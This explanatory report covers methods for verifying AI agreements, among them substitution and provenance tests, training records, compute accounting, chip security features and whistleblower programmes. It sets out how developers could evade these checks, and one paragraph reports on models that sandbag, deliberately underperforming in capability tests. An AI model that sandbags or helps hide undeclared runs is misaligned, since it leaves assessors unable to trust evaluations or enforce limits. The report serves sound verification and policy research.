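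*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents one way to detect occasional model substitution while allowing for a range of legitimate settings. An honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers slightly, whereas occasional substitution adds a few answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write, so the method looks for those few answers. It limited false alarms across a variety of honest providers and still detected low rates of substitution.

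An assessor with legal powers could require the developer to use agreed settings and could also ask for the random seed, the number that determines a model's chance choices. *DiFR* (2025) points out that tests like that of Gao and colleagues, which do not use a shared seed, check only whether answers are statistically consistent with a model. With the same seed and settings, two copies of a model should make nearly the same choices, so each word is evidence of which model produced it. Some differences remain because chips and software round numbers differently. When Cai and colleagues removed the randomness and sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

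### How many alarms would be wrong

Even a good test can produce many false alarms if most developers are honest. Suppose an assessor receives 40 models, of which 2 are substitutes. The test catches 90 per cent of substitutes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other models. On average, it will raise

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 true alarms and 38 × 0.05 = 1.9 false ones.

About half the alarms are therefore false. With the error rates Zhang and colleagues measured for the fingerprinting tool, there would be 1.9 true alarms and 1.1 false ones, so more than a third would still be false.

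A second test of the flagged models would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. In the 40-model example, it would leave about 1.6 true alarms and 0.1 false ones. But a developer whose product runs with an unusual instruction would probably fail both tests. The assessor should therefore ask about settings before repeating the test and not order a halt because of one alarm.

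### Whether one model descends from another

An assessor may also want to know whether a model belongs to a declared lineage. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this that needs only the models' answers. The test relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so the fine-tuned model still resembles its parent.

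The tester gives the suspected parent and the child model the same random prompts and records how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the tester also compares the child with several control models that are known not to be its ancestors. The suspected parent has to agree with the child significantly more often than every control.

Suppose a model agrees with its suspected parent on 60 per cent of prompts and with the closest control on 52 per cent. With 100 prompts, the 8-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With 3,000 prompts, it is more than six times the standard error, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

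Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of public models, over 600 in all, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Using 3,000 prompts, they found 80 to 90 per cent of the real parent–child relationships, and 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships they reported were real. With more prompts, they found more real relationships but also reported more false ones, because with enough data even a slight resemblance between unrelated models becomes statistically significant.

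With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of reported relationships that were real fell to 55 per cent in one collection and below 10 per cent in the other, which included many specialised models. Two medical models may resemble each other simply because both are medical. An assessor would have the same problem with a specialised hacking model if there were few others to compare it with.

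False matches also become more likely when a model has many possible parents. If an assessor checks 50 unrelated candidates separately, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 92 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that addresses this by testing all the candidates together. The method finds the candidate closest to the model in question and checks whether chance could explain the closeness. If not, it adds that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the process with the rest.

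Qiu and colleagues evaluated the method on 455 public models with up to 3 billion weights. When 2 of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list contained both in 96 per cent of cases and had 2.1 names on average. They proved a limit on the method's chance of missing an ancestor, but only for very large numbers of prompts, and they used 100,000 in most of their experiments. The limit also covers only ancestors that are among the candidates.

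Neither group tested models close in size to today's leading systems, and Nikolić and colleagues left out developers who disguise a model's origin. The tests could still help assessors check products. If a company sold a model that descended from none of its declared lineages, they would have good reason to suspect an omission.

Descent tests are much less useful for detecting which version of a model a developer has submitted. An early checkpoint of Cedar could pass, and so could a version heavily fine-tuned to refuse dangerous requests, because both belong to the Cedar lineage and the developer has told the truth about where they came from.

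A developer might also submit a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 UK AISI exercise, one team prepared ten models and a second team of auditors tried to identify which were sandbagging, but could not do so reliably. Several techniques looked promising afterwards, but the researchers already knew which models were underperforming when they tried them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges that ten models and a single auditing team are too few to estimate a detection rate. An assessor should not treat a low score as proof of low ability, even when the model's identity is certain.

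### Checking the weights against a training record

A developer could instead show how it made the model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a "training transcript", which contains the training code and settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and the checkpoints saved during training. In principle, an assessor could repeat the training and check whether it produced the same weights.

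In practice, repeating the training run to check the weights would take as much computing power as the original run, and developers would not want to reveal their data. A dishonest developer might also be able to construct a false transcript that leads to exactly the same weights, which would pass the assessor's check.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for checks that don't require repeating the whole training run. In one, the developer commits to the random seed before training, so it can't later search for a seed that makes a false training history look consistent. The other relies on a model temporarily fitting the data it has just seen unusually well. If the developer's transcript of the run places a batch of text immediately before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should do slightly better on the batch than on similar text it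 hasn't seen.

In experiments, these procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack known from earlier research on proving that a training run took place. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how often the procedures would catch new attacks.

An assessor could also repeat only some of the steps between checkpoints. This saves computing power but can easily miss a small deception. If one of a transcript's 200 segments is false, a random sample of 20 will miss it 90 per cent of the time. Two years after Choi and colleagues published their checks, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-running as an open research problem. Repeating the steps would also require a computing centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call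 "a tall order".

A truthful transcript can also end before the training does. Suppose the developer trains Cedar for 120 days but submits the checkpoint from day 60, with a complete and accurate record of the first 60 days. Every segment will pass verification, because the submitted weights came from that training. The assessor would need other evidence of the second 60 days, such as records of later chip use.

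### Confirming that the tested model is the one in use

Scher and Thiergart consider how one country could trust the results of tests on another's models. The tester must have the right model, the process must protect both sides' secrets, and the tests must measure what they are supposed to. To meet the first two requirements, they suggest trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's data hidden from the other. The chip could then confirm that the code and weights in the test match those used in deployment or training.

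Some current Nvidia chips already offer this feature. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model with 64 simultaneous requests, the feature reduced the text produced per second by less than 3 per cent. Security is a bigger concern. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Cai and colleagues also point out that users have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company running the model. China might well refuse to rely on an American manufacturer's assurance that an American model was genuine.

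An exact comparison of weights avoids the chance errors of the statistical tests, but any change to the file causes a mismatch. A developer that compresses its model before deployment would fail the comparison even if it were honest. The assessor would then have to test the compressed version as well, or use a statistical test to judge whether the difference matters.

All these methods compare the submitted model with something else the assessor can access, such as a trusted copy, a product on sale, a list of possible ancestors, a training record or a deployed set of weights. None of them would reveal Cedar if the developer had never shown it to the assessor or deployed it where outsiders could access it.

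## Looking for training runs missing from the list

A developer can keep the Cedar model to itself, but training it took thousands of chips and several months, so most proposals for finding omitted runs start with the chips. The evidence for these proposals is nearly all engineering analysis. Researchers have designed systems and estimated their errors, but few have built even part of one, and no one has tested a complete system against a developer trying to hide a run.

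### From models to chips

A finished model is easy to copy and hide, so Baker and colleagues considered what else an assessor could count. Accounting for electricity would intrude on much more than AI because it has so many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little physical space. High-end AI chips are a better target because a large run needs thousands of them and they have fewer other uses.

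An assessor could look for the chips or for the data centres that house them. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on the chips. A secret data centre may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites. Small data centres that each look harmless could then together do the work of a big one. The chips all come through a narrow supply chain, so an assessor could start tracking them at the factory.

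Hidden chips also undermine rules that do not mention computing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives the example of a rule that makes a company wait before using a new model internally. An auditor can verify compliance only by knowing that none of the company's chips, including any hidden ones, is running the model early. A rule that halts training when a model reaches a specified capability has the same weakness, because the developer could continue training on chips the assessor cannot see.

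### Compute accounting step by step

Compute accounting means checking that the declared uses of a set of chips add up to all the work those chips could have done. It needs a register of chips, a log of their work, a comparison of the two and an explanation for whatever is left over.

For the register, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin almost immediately if governments let them in. Servers in known places could also estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Baker and colleagues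 also propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Chips sold before the agreement are the hardest to register because nobody tracked them from the factory.

The log records what the chips did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a company that rents out chips could calculate each customer's total:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

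Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. If the company does not measure it, an auditor can assume a typical value or estimate the total computation from power use. A customer could stay under a limit by splitting its work among several cloud companies, so those companies would have to share information to detect this. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect customers who split or modify their work to avoid regulation. Such detection helps only when the developer rents its chips.

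The assessor then compares the log with the register. In the earlier example, the developer attributes 1.3 million of a data centre's two million chip-days to Alder and Birch, but it could have exaggerated that figure. If it claims a utilisation of 30 per cent but actually reached 40, the declared training needed only three quarters of the chip-days claimed, which leaves another 325,000 for Cedar. The assessor therefore has to know how efficiently the declared work could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

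Some of the remainder will have an innocent explanation, such as broken chips, spares or new equipment that nobody has switched on. If 7 per cent of the data centre's capacity was idle, that would account for 140,000 of the 700,000 chip-days the developer has not explained. The assessor would still need an explanation for the other 560,000. Scher and Thiergart say the developer has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, which does not require accounting for every hour.

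### A disclosure scheme for companies

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the most concrete version of such a log. It proposes that companies slow AI progress by moving chips from research to other work, such as serving customers, and let outsiders check that they have done so. Each company would log all the computing it uses. An entry for a research job would list the owner, type of chip, time, code and data, and link to any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. Records of answers to customers would show whether the company later used those answers in training.

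The company would then convert its different chips into a common unit and divide the work into categories. In one example, research that makes AI more capable takes 64 per cent of computing, serving customers takes 19 per cent and 7 per cent is idle. The company might publish these figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not make AI more capable. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

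Cedar's training would appear in a complete log even if the developer had left Cedar off its list of models. To hide the run, the developer would have to keep some chips out of the log or label the run as something else. Dean and Larsen worry about both, especially computing outside the company's own systems and research put in the wrong category. They suggest putting the figures into documents that carry penalties for false statements, such as financial reports. Executives might then investigate their own company to avoid signing something untrue, though this would not help if the executives themselves were lying.

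Dean and Larsen say that the basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6 per cent even under significant pressure to cheat, but this is an estimate for a system that does not exist. In their blog version, they explain that they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

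### What an error of 6 per cent could hide

Suppose that a developer has 100,000 chips and an assessor checks 90 days of work. The chips have 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours available. If the assessor can miss 6 per cent of this, the developer can hide about 13 million chip-hours. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, and a utilisation of 40 per cent, the hidden work comes to

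12.96 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is nearly twice the 10²⁵ operations at which a developer must notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model. It is about a fifth of the 10²⁶ at which California's SB 53, a law on the safety of leading AI models, begins to apply. The table shows how the result changes with the number of chips and the size of the error.

| Chips running for 90 days | Hidden by a 1% error | Hidden by a 3% error | Hidden by a 6% error |
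|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

With a million chips, a 1 per cent error could hide a run above the European threshold, and a 6 per cent error could hide one above California's. Inspectors at a large plutonium plant have the same difficulty, because even a small percentage of the plant's plutonium can be dangerous. *Beyond the Threshold* argues that limits on computing are attractive because, unlike tests of ability, they do not rest on contested benchmarks. That is true of a run the assessor can see, but a company's total computing is much less certain.

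Six per cent of 100,000 chips is 6,000 chips running for the full 90 days, so the error alone could conceal a run of the size that Baker and colleagues' system is meant to find. Some of the error would come from honest mistakes about categories or idle time, so a developer could not exploit all of it. But Dean and Larsen's figure is supposed to hold when companies are trying to cheat, so an assessor should assume that a developer could exploit most of it.

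### Six layers of evidence

An assessor could use other evidence besides logs. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, and each should eventually be able to cover all four of the tasks they set for an assessor. The layers are largely independent, so a developer that gets past one may still be caught by another.

| Layer | What it could reveal about an omitted run | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
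| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of work that is missing from the declaration | Some chips have early versions, which attackers could probably defeat |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Data exchanges that no declared job explains | Needs development; the strongest version requires redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure power, heat and similar signals | More activity than the declared work requires | Needs development, and probably a separate trusted computing centre |
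| Whistleblower programmes | The existence, purpose and location of the run | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between the accounts of people who worked on it | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Messages, purchases or sources that point to the run | In use for other purposes; reliability unclear |

Security features inside the chips could give the clearest view of an omitted run. Each chip would sign a certificate for every job and run only approved system software, so the developer could not skip or delete certificates. Such features are difficult to secure against a state. In 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips at $30,000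 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of this, because specialists can design them for security alone and add them to existing chips. A device that reads traffic between chips might detect the constant exchange of data in a large training run. Sensors are simpler, but they measure only how hard a chip is working, and they do so imprecisely. Baker and colleagues expect both methods to leave considerable margins of error. To reduce them, an assessor might need a device for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

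*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), one of the few experiments on detecting undeclared runs, tests whether the electric current a chip draws can show that the chip is not doing its declared work. The check needs reference measurements of that work, and the experiment includes cases where these are incomplete or corrupt. Such cases matter to an assessor because a developer that supplied the measurements could include an undeclared run in them, and the monitor would then classify that run as normal.

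The three layers that depend on people are closest to ready. Training a large model involves many people, any of whom might know about a run that the developer had not declared. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to an early Gemini model, and these lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres.

Most employees never see what their company tells an assessor, so they can't tell that something is missing. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff view some of the declared claims in confidence. They also propose regular in-person meetings between staff and the assessor, which would make it harder for a company or government to prevent contact. They suggest anonymous reporting and financial rewards as well. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also includes whistleblower protection among its verification methods.

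The value of such a programme depends on how many people know about the run. Suppose each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 95 per cent if 300 people know (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but 18 per cent if 20 people know. In practice the chances are not independent, since a government could choose loyal staff and watch them all. AI systems are also doing more of the engineering, so fewer people may need to know. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will remain involved, particularly in building and running data centres.

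### Matching public models to verified runs

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) offers another way to find omissions. A small secure processor attached to each AI chip would produce receipts for the chip's work. A receipt from training would identify the resulting model, and a later receipt could show that a company was using that model to answer customers. If an agreement required both receipts for every publicly available model, a company that sold Cedar without a verified training run would reveal that it had left the run off its list.

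A company that kept Cedar for research or espionage would never have to present it for matching. Baker and colleagues similarly note that any check of public products would miss a model that a state used only for cyberattacks or disinformation. To detect internal models, the receipts would have to account for all the chips' work. The proposal also provides for this, and the secure processor could confirm that a chip was idle or offline.

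The secure processors would need protection too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international body that would register chip factories, chips and data centres, oversee production, and examine a random sample of finished devices, for example one in every thousand. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), which is a respectable chance of catching an attempt to train a large model in secret. But Aarne and Petrie say that a few compromised chips could be enough to fine-tune a model against the rules, and one might be enough to steal a model. Sampling one device in a thousand would almost certainly miss such a small number.

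### Hidden and scattered chips

Receipts and logs don't help assessors find chips that nobody has registered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, proposed an agreement in 2025 that would register even very small groups of chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would monitor any group with more computing power than 16 H100s. This threshold is equivalent to about two ordinary AI servers, far below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

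MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines a gap in this rule. A developer could spread a run over many small groups of chips, each below the limit, and link them over ordinary internet connections. The agreement already prohibited this, but inspectors who found one group would have had trouble proving that it was part of a larger run. MIRI's researcher simulated such training and proposed a second limit, based on memory. Any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to be registered.

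According to the simulation, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret distributed run and requires five times as many sites. The developer would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians to set up and maintain each one. MIRI concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret, given whistleblowers, foreign intelligence and inspections of suspected sites. The argument about technicians is persuasive, but the conclusion is less certain. The simulation extends published results to scales that nobody has tried, and a state might accept twice the cost. MIRI also assumes that governments will find nearly all existing chips when the agreement starts, and that they will demand such inspections, which no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has done in almost 30 years.

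Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips. In their example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. They could still answer customers' questions, since sending text takes little bandwidth, but they could not usefully join a large distributed training run. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. The limit would work for registered chips, and would prevent a developer from quietly combining several declared groups to train Cedar.

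Hidden data centres also leave evidence outside the AI industry. Satellites can photograph construction and measure heat. Suppliers know who bought cooling equipment and transformers, and a company's accounts may show spending that its declared activities don't explain. Baker and colleagues treat all this as supporting evidence, because a careful state could disguise a site or forge documents. But disguise takes more money and people, and each additional person could inform intelligence agencies or whistleblower programmes. The American think tank IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation.

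### Why a fixed threshold loses its value

Better training methods and a growing supply of faster chips both make an omitted run easier to hide. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve this amount every year. The developer with 100,000 chips can hide 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is too few today but would be enough after about two and a half years. If the developer's total computing power also doubles every year, the amount it can hide grows too, and would be enough after about 15 months.

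An agreement could lower its threshold regularly, but it would then cover more and more developers, and the assessor would have to measure ever smaller amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent violations indefinitely at a fixed amount of computing or level of ability. They think verification should concentrate on the most advanced systems, so that governments understand new abilities and can prepare defences before those abilities spread. If defences took longer to prepare, states could slow the growth by limiting chip production or large experiments with new algorithms, though Baker and colleagues warn that this would be costly.

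Lifland points out that researchers can keep finding better methods while large runs are delayed. The next large run can then use all of those methods at once. A developer that observes a halt on large runs may therefore still be making a later secret run cheaper, unless the agreement also covers the computing used for smaller experiments.

### The secrets in the records

An assessor could reduce a 6 per cent error by collecting more detailed records, but Daley argues that this would also expose more secrets. He builds on Coe and Vaynman's account of monitoring, and adds that the problems of AI verification make one another worse. If governments protect their secrets by restricting what the assessor sees, some uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand more monitoring. Better AI analysis does not break this cycle, because it helps a rival as well as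 the assessor.

Dean and Larsen's log shows how this could happen. A total of chip-hours reveals little about how a company trains its models. But to tell whether the company has miscategorized a job, an auditor needs to know about its code, its data and the jobs it started, and a rival could learn from these which experiments the company thought worth repeating at large scale. Daley's hypothetical agreement is fairly modest, since countries could continue the large runs they declared. An agreement that could halt a run would give a country more reason to hide one, so its rival would probably want even more detail.

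Several researchers reply that an assessor can check a record without reading it. An article in Lawfare describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data. The program could add up the chip-hours in a log and report only whether more than 1 per cent were unexplained. In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the parties would likewise agree on a narrow set of claims to check and keep models, training data and customer data private.

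A program that looks for omissions will give the wrong answer if the log it works from is incomplete, even if its calculations are perfect. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes recording the evidence as it arises. Simple devices on a data centre's cables would turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The assessor would receive the hashes at once, while the developer kept the data. Later the assessor would pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to put the matching data into an isolated computer that released only an agreed answer. The developer could not rewrite its records after learning which ones the assessor had picked.

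The draft calls for equipment that governments could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, at less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. It also acknowledges that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, because the system will not deter cheating if a developer can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, and the agreement will collapse if the assessor treats every malfunction as a violation.

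Harack and colleagues support a similar approach. They assume that militaries will use AI secretly and that a treaty may have to cover even this secret work. They also assume that distributed training will work almost as well as training in one place, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They expect rules on data centres to become verifiable within a few years, but judge that the rules would not be verifiable if governments introduced them today, because the plan depends on new monitoring equipment and a jointly verified data centre. IFP recommends that the United States start building a fully verifiable data centre.

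Private checks address much of Daley's concern about the contents of logs. They do less to stop a rival from learning how much computing power a country has from the register of chips. They also leave some uncertainty, so domestic opponents could still say that the assessor saw too little. Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other authors, describe three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They also discuss how the two countries could develop the methods through research that both trust. Joint research might make a yes-or-no answer easier to defend at home, because each country's engineers would know how the system produced it.

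In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a non-specialist's overview, David (in Somerville) (2026) suggests that pausing training today, before any of these methods is ready, would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can confirm that a building full of chips is switched off without learning anything about the models inside. But its owner would lose all the permitted work those chips could do, which gives governments a practical reason to develop the better methods.
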